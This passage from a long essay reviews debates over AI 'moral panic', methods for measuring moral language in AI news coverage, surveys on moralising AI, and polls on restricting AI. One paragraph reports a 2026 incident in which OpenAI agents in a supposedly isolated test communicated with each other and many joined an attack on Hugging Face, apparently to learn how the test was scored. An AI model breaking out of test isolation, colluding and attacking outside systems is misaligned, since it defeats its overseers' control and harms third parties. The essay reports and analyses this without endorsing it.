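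Parts of Cohen's account fit the AI debate. Journalists write headlines warning that machines could kill everyone, public figures condemn the threat, experts diagnose it, and legislators propose exceptional laws. But Luccioni and LaCroix admit two large differences. In Cohen's account, the alarm came from outside the condemned group, whereas they say that the alarm about AI comes mainly from the chief executives, leading scientists and investors of AI companies. The target is also an imaginary, superhuman version of a commercial product rather than a group of marginal people. They call this an *inverted* panic.

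Many of the people who warn do not work for AI companies, which counts against the idea of inversion. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google when he signed the extinction statement, along with more than 350 others according to Goudarzi (2023). He left so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this would affect the company. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the volunteers of PauseAI want to shut down the projects that their warnings are said to advertise.

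People who don't work for an AI company can still have a stake in the debate. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about $4.2 million. Elon Musk started his own AI company in the same year he signed the pause letter. Safety researchers and bias researchers also get grants because people are worried. But these interests can't explain everyone's views, least of all those of people who gave up well-paid jobs.

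Luccioni and LaCroix can answer that motives don't matter, because a sincere protester may still help advertise the companies. That preserves their conclusion about profit if someone can show that protests have this effect. But it gives up the claim that AI inverts Cohen's ordinary case. If outsiders raise much of the alarm, AI looks more like that case, and the question is whether the alarm exceeds the harm. Cohen could compare newspaper reports with the number of broken windows in Clacton. There is no similar count to check the fear of extinction against, so calling it a panic assumes that the danger is small, which is what the two sides disagree about.

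The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder test for both. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. Luccioni and LaCroix understate this in a footnote, saying only that the agents went online to examine datasets. It is no longer reasonable to treat software that attacks outside computers without instructions as a projection of people's fears. But METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which is very different from trying to kill people.

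Luccioni and LaCroix mainly object that talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failure look like a quirk of the machine. OpenAI was responsible for the test and for keeping the agents inside it, but that doesn't mean that the agents' independence is a myth, or that admitting it would excuse the company. In many places, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite he neither ordered nor expected, even though the dog acted on its own.

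## How do researchers measure moral language about AI, and what have they found?

Claims that the press spreads panic about AI, or advertises it, cover thousands of articles, so researchers test them by content analysis, which means sorting texts into categories and counting them. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) describes a surge of studies in recent years. Their results often conflict, partly because few of the methods measure moral judgement itself. Most measure something related, such as danger, a negative tone, or ethics as a topic.

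### Coding by hand

The oldest method is to write a codebook that defines each category, train people to apply it, and count the articles that fit. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) used this method in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, a study of 399 articles that five newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. Three graduate students recorded each article's topics, the risks and benefits it mentioned, and how specific it was about them.

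Business was the main topic of 35 percent of the articles, while ethics was the main topic of only 25 articles. But the share that at least touched on ethics rose from 8 percent in 2017 to 27 percent in 2018. Most journalists raised a general worry, such as privacy, in the headline, introduction or last paragraph without discussing it further. The extinction frame was already in American newspapers, but in a vague form, and journalists were more specific about misuse and lost jobs.

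Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020), in *AI in the headlines*, found that journalists covering AI's ethical issues mostly treated them as practical or procedural matters rather than as moral debate. In an interview for NC State, *How We Write About AI Ethics* (2020), the researchers said reporters were doing a good job with complex questions but had room to improve. Medical coverage was more positive. Frost and Carter (2020), in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications*, coded 136 articles and found that 131 presented the technology as social progress.

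To check that a result is more than one person's opinion, several coders label the same articles independently. Chuan and colleagues used 40 articles for this and reached an average agreement of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Many researchers use a statistic called kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker had eleven people code 1,588 articles from American, British, German and Swiss newspapers, all from the two years before ChatGPT. The coders' kappa for frames, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70. If they had about ten options and would agree by chance a tenth of the time, they agreed about 73 percent of the time overall (0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9). That is respectable for a judgement of this kind, but another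 coder would still have labelled about one frame in four differently.

Agreement among coders also doesn't show that the categories are the right ones. Zai and colleagues use an "ethics and morality" frame for articles that weigh right and wrong or discuss human values and bias. But their coders put a warning that AI could destroy humanity under "boon and bane", and a call for new laws under "public accountability". The claim that companies have no right to gamble with our lives is a moral argument, but coders could put it under any of the three.

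Zai and colleagues call ethics and morality the rarest of their six frames, but their breakdown by speaker assigns 588 of 6,841 coded frames (9 percent) to ethics and morality and only 301 to public accountability. The 9 percent probably understates how much moral argument the newspapers printed. Another 277 frames were apocalyptic, about the downfall of humanity or the loss of control.

### Counting moral words

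Dictionary studies use a list of words instead of human coders. The Moral Foundations Dictionary of 2009 groups words by the concerns in moral foundations theory, such as harm, loyalty and purity, and a program counts how often they appear in a text. The program gives the same counts for the same text, so researchers don't need to check agreement between coders. However, these counts may not measure moral language at all.

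Dictionaries of moral words miss a great deal of moral language. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) points out that people express moral attitudes in many indirect ways, including remarks with no moral words, such as "I can't believe that happened". Both this work and *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset for testing the moral reasoning of language models, cite evidence that people's use of dictionary words is linked to their moral concerns for some foundations but not for others. So if a newspaper rarely used words for purity when writing about AI, that would not show that its writers were indifferent to purity.

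The lists also count words that carry no moral judgement. This is a particular problem with AI, because "safety", "fairness" and "bias" are all names of technical research topics. It affects the counts of "safety" on OpenAI's website, and it can affect any attempt to measure moral language in headlines.

One remedy is to train a language model on texts that people have labelled, so that it learns from whole passages. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) reports that such a model scored 4 to 12 percent higher than existing tools on the kinds of text it was trained on, and up to 17 percent higher on four other collections. The score is the probability that a tool ranks a text containing a given moral concern above a text without it. The model still depends on the judgement of whoever labelled the examples, and good results on Reddit and Twitter don't guarantee good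 results on newspaper reports about AI.

### Topic models

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same articles, without needing a list in advance. Researchers then decide what each group is about. The model can process far more text than people can, but it usually identifies subjects rather than frames. For example, it could identify "AI and healthcare" as a subject without distinguishing articles that praise a hospital from those that condemn one.

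Some researchers combine a topic model with hand coding. Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) did this for American newspapers in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, and they describe coverage that moves between AI as a "helping hand" and AI as Frankenstein's monster. Zai and colleagues report that the 2022 study also found ethical frames to be more common in articles about military AI, which fits the prominence of moral arguments in the campaign against autonomous weapons.

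Zai and colleagues ran software on the same newspaper coverage that their coders had read, which is more useful for judging the method. Their model sorted the text into 100 topics, taking into account whether the language was positive, negative or neutral. Two of the researchers then matched each topic to a frame by reading its 15 most characteristic words. For example, they matched a topic with the words "firm", "investor", "boom", "venture" and "nvidia" to economic optimism. The two agreed well (a kappa of 0.83), but that only shows that they read the word lists the same way. Another program looked for the people and organisations who spoke in the articles.

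| What the researchers measured | Coders | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Progress frame, share of frames | 35.5% | 29.6% |
| Economic consequences frame | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty frame | 16% | 8.3% |
| Journalists, share of voices | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Politicians, share of voices | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The two methods agree fairly well on subjects but poorly on who is speaking. The software recognised politicians because reporters give their names and titles, but it couldn't distinguish those who spoke from those the reporter only mentioned. It missed journalists because they seldom name themselves.

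The coders and the software also disagree about tone, which matters more here. The coders judged 78 percent of the progress frames favourable to AI, while the software found more unfavourable than favourable ones. The software relies on combinations of words without their context, so it may classify a report about AI that catches deadly tumours early as unfavourable. A researcher who had used only the software would have concluded that the press was mostly worried about AI's effects on everyday life, the opposite of what the coders' judgments suggest.

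### Who warns whom: the change after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used a method based on frame semantics, which keeps more of a sentence's meaning. In this linguistic theory, a "frame" is a type of situation with roles to fill, which differs from Entman's use of the term. The word "warn" calls up a situation in which a speaker warns someone about a topic. In a headline about artists who warn against AI-generated images, software can label "artists" as the speaker and the images as the topic.

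Researchers in one study collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI that were published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The articles came from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. Software then labelled 49,120 sentences. According to the study's abstract, coverage rose tenfold after the release, but the monthly average in the paper rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold.

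Alarmed language became more common. Situations involving danger rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of everything the software labelled, and the share of warnings roughly tripled. The proportion of articles with at least one sign of danger also rose, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, but this is weaker evidence because each article mentioned AI about a third more often, which gave the software more chances to find such a sign. By a rough calculation, those extra mentions alone could account for the whole increase in that proportion.

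Software can tell that a sentence is about danger but not whether AI is the danger or the protection. Two people therefore read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period, and agreed on more than 75 percent of them. One found that AI was the source of danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from particular abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams. Sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI about doubled, to between 28 and 30.5 percent. So the new alarm was not mainly about extinction, even though the later period included the pause letter of March 2023. (Some of the extra warnings may be due to that letter rather than to ChatGPT, and a simple comparison of before and after can't separate them.)

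In press coverage, the share of sentences that cast AI as a thinker or speaker fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent, although their number grew about fivefold. The falling share goes against a common complaint that the press increasingly describes AI as a being that thinks and acts. The software did not count every form of this, such as calling a chatbot "she".

Ryazanov and colleagues looked only at sentences that contain "AI" or "ChatGPT", so they miss a condemnation in the next sentence if it refers to AI only as "it". A text can also describe danger without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, as a storm warning does.

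Studies of other newspapers also suggest that the press became wary but not hysterical. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo up to September 2023 as more critical than people had assumed. *Disappointment or hype?* reports that three American dailies took a cautious tone and emphasized current uses over speculation. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. These results are hard to compare because each team invents its own categories. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, proposes four shared categories, including how new a technology seems and how writers evaluate it.

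### Reading closely

Critical discourse analysts study how wording and grammar assign power and blame, and they do little counting. For example, "the algorithm refused her claim" and "the insurer used software to refuse her claim" can describe the same event, but only the second presents the insurer as responsible.

In *The AI doctor will see you now*, titled after a Wall Street Journal headline, Mercedes Bunz and Marco Braghieri closely read health news about AI. They argue that describing an AI system as better than human experts puts it above criticism, and that casting it as a doctor hides how it works, leaving readers no room for ethical concerns. A dictionary of moral words would find nothing in that headline. Close readings like this one usually offer no agreement statistic, and instead quote the text so readers can judge for themselves. Because someone looking for evasive wording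 can always find some, the method is better at showing how a frame works than how common it is.

Qualitative coding is a compromise between close reading and a fixed codebook. Smith and colleagues used it to compare public and scholarly writing on generative AI and Black communities. They read the 28 public texts for themes, turned the themes into categories under Entman's four functions, and coded the texts again. Even business outlets such as Forbes blamed history and present-day institutions for the harm. Thirteen of the 28 texts recommended regulation, and six urged people to resist the technology. The two most recent texts on the harm that data centres do to Black communities recommended nothing, although campaigners elsewhere were already demanding that construction stop.

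This approach can also find what texts leave out, which is hard for software. Almost nobody in either set of texts treated Black communities as people who should decide what AI is for. Only three of the 91 research papers drew on community members as sources of knowledge rather than as subjects of study.

The study is less informative about morality than its use of Entman suggests. Under moral judgement, Smith and colleagues recorded whether a text called generative AI harmful, beneficial or both, which leaves out whether the writer thought anyone had done wrong. The team also did little to check its coding. It tested its form for the research papers on five of them and then divided up the rest, and the main text gives no figure for agreement between coders. The main text also states that no paper recommended regulation, but a table in the same article counts five that did. The researchers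 say they began with the conviction that anti-Black racism is structural and not a flaw in datasets, and two of the six work at Google Research. Readers can allow for a declared starting point, but an independent coder would have been a better safeguard.

### Asking a language model for the moral

The newest method is to ask a language model what lesson a news story teaches. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) uses this method to compare news coverage across regions. Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) had already compared coverage in 12 countries, but with older methods that have the limits described above. According to Piper and Pearman, that study found North American coverage relatively negative.

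Piper and Pearman searched 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search returned 48,201 articles, many of them irrelevant (some were about Air India). They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, name three central topics for each article and kept the 8,924 for which AI was one of the three. They also drew 1,000 of the rejected articles from each region for comparison.

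The researchers then gave each article to GPT-4o and to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model stated the moral of the story in one sentence, then reduced that sentence to one to three keywords. North American articles stood out for words such as "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", and for how rarely "progress", "prosperity" and "cooperation" appeared. An article counted as cautionary if a model gave it at least one of 13 keywords, including "risk", "safety", "justice" and "trust".

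North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than those from the other regions. Piper and Pearman also had the models label each article as positive, neutral or negative, to test whether this gap reflected a specific worry about AI or a general preference for bad news.

| Estimated share of negative articles | North America | Other three regions |
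|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% |
| Comparison articles | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American articles were more negative in both groups, but those about AI were less often negative than the others, which counts against the view that American journalists are especially negative about AI. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same sentiment label, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper they left out. The remaining gap is with China and India, since the difference from the Middle East practically disappeared. Piper and Pearman conclude that North American caution about AI largely reflects a broader habit of negative reporting, and that policymakers shouldn't mistake it for a worldwide judgement of the technology.

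### How far to trust the models

The two models' results for the morals did not match well. Piper and Pearman compared the models' keyword rankings using a measure that runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists, with the most weight on the top of the list. The rankings scored 0.32 for the top 10 keywords and 0.40 for the top 100.

Human annotators rated the keywords more favorably. Without knowing which model had produced them, they judged 96 percent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, in a sample of 100 articles about AI. But relevance is an easy test to pass. For example, "risk" and "progress" may both be relevant to a report on self-driving cars, yet the report counts as cautionary if its keywords include "risk" and not if they include only "progress." A harder test would have people write down the moral before seeing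 what the models wrote.

The choice of model affected the results about as much as an article's region did. GPT-4o's odds of giving a cautionary keyword were about half of Gemini's, and the odds for Chinese and Indian articles were about half of those for North American ones. Putting the article before the question in the prompt also raised the odds of the answer "neutral" over "negative" by between 9 and 46 percent, depending on the rest of the prompt. Piper and Pearman gave every article to both models and chose at random among eight versions of the prompt, so these effects should be similar across regions. The comparison between regions may therefore be sound, but the absolute share of cautionary articles depends too much on the model and prompt to be quoted as a fact about the press.

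The keyword list is also open to dispute. "Trust" and "fairness" count as caution even when the moral is that fair access to AI builds trust. "Greed" and "exploitation" do not count, although they are among the words most typical of North American coverage, so the measure picks up prudence better than blame.

### Does adjusting for sentiment remove the thing itself?

The drop from 15.1 points to 5.0 after adjusting for sentiment has two possible explanations, and both would produce the same statistics. Perhaps North American editors prefer bad news on every subject, and articles about bad news tend to have cautionary morals. The adjustment would then be right, because it removes a preference unrelated to AI. Or perhaps a journalist concludes that an AI company is behaving recklessly and writes an article that says so, and the model labels the article negative because it is a warning. In that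 case the adjustment removes part of the moral judgement that Piper and Pearman set out to measure.

The wording of the prompts makes the second explanation more plausible. The sentiment prompts in the paper's appendix ask how the article represents AI, not whether the article is gloomy. Articles that represent AI badly are very often the same ones whose moral is to be careful with AI, so controlling for one comes close to controlling for the other.

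The same wording weakens the comparison with other news. In those 4,000 articles, AI was a side issue or did not appear at all, and it is unclear how a model should answer when asked how an article about an airline represents AI. A better control would be the tone of each outlet's reporting on unrelated subjects or on other new technologies. Without that control, 5.0 points is probably too low an estimate of North America's particular caution about AI, and 15.1 may be too high.

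The term "negativity bias" also implies that coverage in the other regions is the normal case. China Daily, which supplied 700 of the 1,686 Chinese articles about AI, belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and journalists in the Gulf can't criticise national projects freely. The difference may be due as much to compulsory positive coverage elsewhere as to negative coverage in New York. The articles also stop in September 2024, before the superintelligence statement and the bills of 2026.

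### From the page to the reader

None of these methods can show that readers adopt an article's frames. Readers may skip the article, disbelieve it, or remember only the headline. If a newspaper's readers share its view of AI, they may have chosen the newspaper because they already held that view, or its editors may be following their opinions. Chuan and colleagues say they do not assume that coverage causes opinion.

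To find out how framing affects an audience, researchers have to show different articles to different people. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis, started with a small count of frames in three newspapers and a cable news network, where most of the coverage was positive. It then tested the effect of such frames in an experiment.

Media coverage of AI can also differ from public opinion. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* summarises a report by Carma, a company that sells media monitoring. Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets. It rated 57 percent of the coverage positive and found that chief executives were the most visible and most consistently positive commentators. In most of those markets, the public was less excited about AI than the coverage suggested.

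## When does opposition to AI become a moral conviction?

Readers may not adopt the moral arguments that newspapers print, so to learn whether people hold moral convictions about AI, psychologists have to ask them. Asking how strongly they oppose AI isn't enough, because a mere preference can be strong too.

### Three tests

The simplest way to measure moral conviction is to ask people about it. Linda Skitka and her colleagues typically ask how far a person's position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs, with answers from "not at all" to "very much". This method's weakness is that respondents have to decide for themselves what "moral" means. A man who finds a machine-written eulogy disgusting might think it deeply wrong but never describe his objection as "moral".

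The other approach is to look at how people treat trade-offs. It grew out of 1990s research by Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca on "protected values", which people say they would not give up for any benefit. Researchers using this approach look for three signs of a moral conviction. The sample statements below are illustrations, not items from a published survey.

| Test | Sample statement | What agreement suggests |
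|---|---|---|
| Consequence insensitivity | "I would still oppose AI romantic companions if they proved safe and made people happier." | The person is not weighing risks against benefits |
| Quantity insensitivity | "Letting one company sell them is as wrong as letting a hundred do it." | The wrong lies in the act, not in the amount of harm |
| Universalism | "Selling them would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved." | The objection is more than a taste or a local rule |

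A taste can pass the first test. If the voice of a machine-read audiobook irritates someone, no safety record will make her enjoy it. Universalism is better at ruling out tastes, but neither test is enough alone.

### From headlines to behaviour

Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues applied these tests in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that reports four studies. In the first, they analysed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found about as much moral language about AI as about genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and vaccines. Inzlicht's summary, in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the number of headlines as 69,890 and says that AI ranked above both GMOs and vaccines and that the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

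Moral language can support a technology as well as condemn it. In 2021, for example, many commentators condemned people who refused vaccines. The headlines therefore show that all three subjects attract moral language, but not that the public objects to them equally.

The surveys suggest a difference. In 2016 Yoel Inbar, who also worked on the AI preprint, reported with Sydney Scott and Paul Rozin that 64 percent of the Americans they surveyed opposed genetically modified food. About 45 percent of the whole sample wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. When Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, between 6 and 44 percent opposed each one. Even the least popular use had only about as many opponents of every kind as modified food had absolute ones. (The surveys are years apart, so this comparison is rough.)

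Most people who opposed AI showed all three signs of moral conviction. If that was true for every application, such opponents made up at least 3 percent of the public for the least opposed use and at least 22 percent for the most opposed. But it may not have been true for every application. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered four applications in two studies, reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for only three of the four applications: AI art, AI companions and legal AI.

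The researchers then asked whether people moralise each application separately. They used structural equation models, which test whether a few unobserved variables, called latent factors, can account for the pattern in people's answers. A model with a single factor fitted best, meaning that someone who moralises AI art is also likely to moralise AI lawyers, although the two raise different practical problems.

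The researchers interpret the single factor as a general moral sentiment towards AI. That is plausible, but the factor shows only that the answers are correlated. People could also object to all of these products because they distrust the companies behind them or believe that the products all rely on stolen data. In the early version, the researchers also argued that moral attitudes come first and shape people's later rationalisations. In the latest abstract, they more cautiously call resistance "partly moral in nature".

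Inzlicht was less cautious in his summary, writing that when someone offers three reasons against AI and each fails under scrutiny, "you’re probably not watching someone think. You’re watching someone feel." In support, he could cite another survey finding, that people who moralised AI usually gave practical reasons for opposing it. Those reasons may be excuses, but a practical reason can also be a moral one. "It puts illustrators out of work" describes a consequence, and many people who say it also think the consequence is unjust. People often have several reasons for a belief and may first mention the one they expect a stranger to accept.

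For the fourth study, the researchers brought back participants from two of the surveys, 75 and 573 days later, and gave them a task in which using AI would benefit them. Another version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a grading task. People who had moralised AI more in the survey used it less. A moralisation score one standard deviation higher was associated with 42 percent less use. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average person and someone who moralises AI more than five people in six. If the average person used AI for 50 tasks in a hundred, the person with the higher score would use it for 29. If the 42 percent refers to odds, as results from models of yes-or-no choices often do, it would be about 37 tasks.

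This is the most impressive of the four results, because attitudes in surveys often predict behaviour poorly, and 573 days is a long time. But the result doesn't show that the conviction caused the behaviour. Someone who had never learned to use AI, or had found it unreliable, might for that reason have both scored high in the survey and avoided AI later. Comparing people who had used AI equally often before the survey would help to separate these explanations.

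People who dislike AI don't always resist its influence. *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report from Ракурс, describes experiments by researchers at City St George's, University of London, with more than 1,250 people. Participants made investment decisions with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could then revise their decisions. Most preferred a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them just as much. Their preference probably mattered less because they did not choose their adviser. People who dislike AI may avoid opening a chatbot but still be influenced by what it tells them.

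### What "nothing would change my mind" can mean

Someone who says no benefit would change her mind may hold a principle. For instance, she may believe that a defendant has a right to a human judge, and that replacing the judge with a quicker or more accurate machine would still violate that right.

But she may not believe the hypothetical premise that AI companions have proved safe and beneficial. If she thinks that the companies would fake the evidence, or that the harm would take twenty years to appear, she may answer based on what she expects to happen instead. Her objection would then depend entirely on consequences, but the survey would record it as insensitive to them. Researchers could check for this by asking participants whether they think such proof is possible and who would have to provide it.

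She may also be signalling. Saying "never" in a survey has no consequences for her, and it lets her show the researcher, or herself, what sort of person she is. The fourth study suggests that signalling isn't the full explanation, since people passed up a benefit to avoid AI. It is weaker evidence against the second explanation, because people who distrust AI would also avoid it.

People can sincerely say they would never compromise a value and then change their minds. In experiments published in 2000, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people who had called a value absolute to think of cases where the benefits would be great enough to justify breaking it. Many then stopped calling it absolute. Perhaps they had taken "no matter how great the benefits" to mean any benefit they could easily imagine.

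Opposing a use of AI is also different from wanting to restrict its development. A woman who thinks it is wrong to have a romance with a chatbot may not want a law against it, just as many people condemn adultery without wanting to criminalise it. If she does want a law, it might forbid companies to sell such companions but not to train larger models. Conversely, signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement such as Johnnie Moore wanted AI tools for medicine. They might happily use AI in the grading task and still vote for a ban.

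The three tests would also work badly for opposition to superintelligence. Someone might support a ban only because she thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. She would fail the first test, since proof of safety would end her objection. Yet she could pass the other two, quantity insensitivity and universalism, by reasoning only about consequences. If the first superintelligence kills everyone, building one is as bad as building ten, and building it is just as deadly in a country where everyone approves. A survey that relied on those two tests would wrongly classify her fear as a moral conviction.

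### Which uses people accept

The details of an AI application matter a great deal to people, and they would hardly matter if most people reacted to "AI" as a single moral category. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans judge 100 applications, from improving the style of a personal message to sentencing criminals. Each participant saw 12 applications and ticked whichever of five qualities they saw in each one: risk, a benefit to somebody, dishonesty, unnaturalness or a loss of accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

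Thanking an AI assistant scored highest for acceptability, at 6.01. Letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons scored lowest, at 1.31, and 94 percent of those who judged it called it risky. Eriksson and colleagues tested how well the five qualities predict acceptability by leaving out one application at a time, fitting a model to the other 99, and predicting the missing rating. The model accounted for 91.4 percent of the variation between applications. A model using only risk and benefit accounted for 69.6 percent.

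Risk and benefit explain much of what the public accepts, but people also respond to dishonesty, unnaturalness and the loss of accountability. For uses by organisations, an application's predicted rating is about 0.9 points lower when the share of people who call it dishonest is 40 percentage points higher and its other qualities are the same. A campaigner who shows only that an AI system is safe would not address those objections.

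The 91.4 percent probably exaggerates how well the model explains these judgments, because a person who already dislikes an application may tick every bad quality for it. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the views of people who accepted each application and people who rejected it, giving the two groups equal weight. The model then accounted for only 46.6 percent of the variation, just short of the 50 percent they had set as the target for their main test. That figure may be too low, because some people reject an application because they have noticed that it is dishonest, and the adjustment removes part of that effect. The true figure is probably between the two.

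In the same check, people who accepted an application and those who rejected it had similar views about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) and which reduced accountability (0.66), but they hardly agreed about which were beneficial (0.20). Some opponents who seem unmoved by AI's benefits may therefore not see the benefits that supporters see.

These results are compatible with the single factor in the moralisation preprint. Suppose Anna rates every use of AI two points lower than Ben does, but both prefer AI tutors to AI judges. A single factor can capture the gap between them, while the five qualities explain the ranking they share. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, differences between applications accounted for 36.7 percent of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from differences between people, their reactions to particular applications, and noise.

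The participants showed little concern for AI systems themselves. They rated it fairly acceptable (5.24) for an organisation to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing. Deleting a personal AI companion that asks not to be "killed" scored 4.75, also on the acceptable side of the midpoint. This public would be hard to persuade with Thomas Metzinger's argument for a moratorium, although participants may just have disbelieved the machine's claims.

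### Moral benefits or moral risks

Surveys show less about how people put their views together than about how many people hold them. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) held 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and used computers to analyse millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that moral views fell broadly into two groups. Some people stressed problems such as bias or concentrated power and favoured caution, while others stressed the good that AI could do and favoured continued or faster development. Participants who raised moral issues tended to emphasise either the benefits or the risks rather than a mix of the two.

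One participant, Deepak, compared AI companies to the British traders who bought cheap Indian cotton and sold it back as cloth, ruining the local industry. Raymond hoped that AI might pull humanity out of a "downward spiral". Others denied that companies had to choose between ethics and profit. Davood, for example, thought nobody would use a model they couldn't trust.

This one-sidedness resembles moral conviction, but the interviews can't establish that it is. A person may mention only risks because she has weighed the benefits and found them small, or because her job is to look for risks. The interviewees were professionals, who may think about AI differently from the public, and the last interviews took place three years before the bills of 2026. The interviews do show that people who want to speed AI up can be as one-sided as people who want to slow it down. The moralisation preprint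 could not have shown this, because it reports the results of its three tests only for opponents.

### Is it a mistake to moralise AI?

Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, who co-wrote the preprint, worry about what moral conviction does to the debate. In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello argues that critics who refuse to engage are absent when others decide how to govern AI. In his introduction to her essay, Inzlicht complains that people hold strong opinions about AI that they sometimes refuse to examine. He thinks that we should moralise as little as possible, and that when we do, our judgments should respond to evidence. As a warning, he cites the many people who have regarded homosexuality as an abomination. Their objection did not depend on any harm, so evidence that gay people harm nobody could not refute it.

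A moral conviction that ignores consequences can protect a prejudice as easily as a right. Critics of AI who repeat a false claim about how much water a chatbot uses make it easy for companies to dismiss their better objections.

The reply is that some refusals *should* hold whatever the benefits. Ramezani et al. (2026) mention slavery among the issues that people came to moralise long ago. Someone who would oppose slavery even if it doubled national income understands the evidence about income but thinks it has no bearing on whether one person may own another, so she hasn't closed her mind to evidence. We would think worse of her if she asked to see the figures before deciding. Similarly, someone who believes that nobody may risk other people's lives without asking them need not change her mind when she hears how large the benefits might be.

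In a second essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that a principled refusal of AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people moralise. This is a better question than whether moralising is bad in general, and the answer will depend on how the AI is used. The case for a principled refusal is much stronger for AI that chooses whom to kill than for AI that edits emails.

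Someone who opposes a use of AI on principle can reasonably ignore its benefits, but not every other fact about it. For example, a woman who says that a defendant deserves a human judge can reasonably ignore a study showing that AI judges would save money. But she needs to consider what the AI would do, because her principle doesn't apply if it only schedules hearings and a human still decides each case. If she adds that AI judges make more mistakes, that is a factual claim, and she should drop it if tests show the opposite. The surveys' measure of consequence insensitivity doesn't distinguish people who would drop the claim from people who would keep repeating it.

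People who favour AI can stop listening too. One professional interviewed by Anthis and colleagues said that when he hears a word like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely". Another said his ethics were already settled, so there was no reason to keep discussing them. Researchers could ask supporters of AI the matching question, whether they would still want development to continue if it proved harmful. Without their answers, nobody can say whether opponents are unusually closed to evidence or whether people on both sides treat moral issues this way.

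## Which framings change public support for restrictions?

Most people hold no moral conviction against AI, so campaigners who want a law have to persuade people who could go either way. This is harder than polls suggest. Polls regularly find large majorities for restricting AI, but the size of the majority depends on the other options the pollster offers. When researchers have assigned messages at random, support has changed by only a few points.

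### Support depends on the alternative

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters. The institute favours regulating AI. It recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join, then weighted the sample to resemble the electorate. Respondents had to choose between two policies at a time.

| Choice | More restrictive option | Less restrictive option | Not sure |
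|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban on more powerful systems or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban on more powerful systems or safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| No local data centre, or one with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No local data centre, or one with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Voters mostly preferred standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation. Only 21 percent chose the ban over standards, so at least two in three of the people who chose it over no regulation did not choose it over the milder option of standards. The ban would have lasted until research proved the systems safe, so people in this debate would usually call it a pause.

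The wording also favored the standards, because the institute described them as preventing people from making biological weapons with AI and preventing AI from evading human control. Respondents who doubt that anyone can write such standards might have chosen differently if the question had mentioned that doubt.

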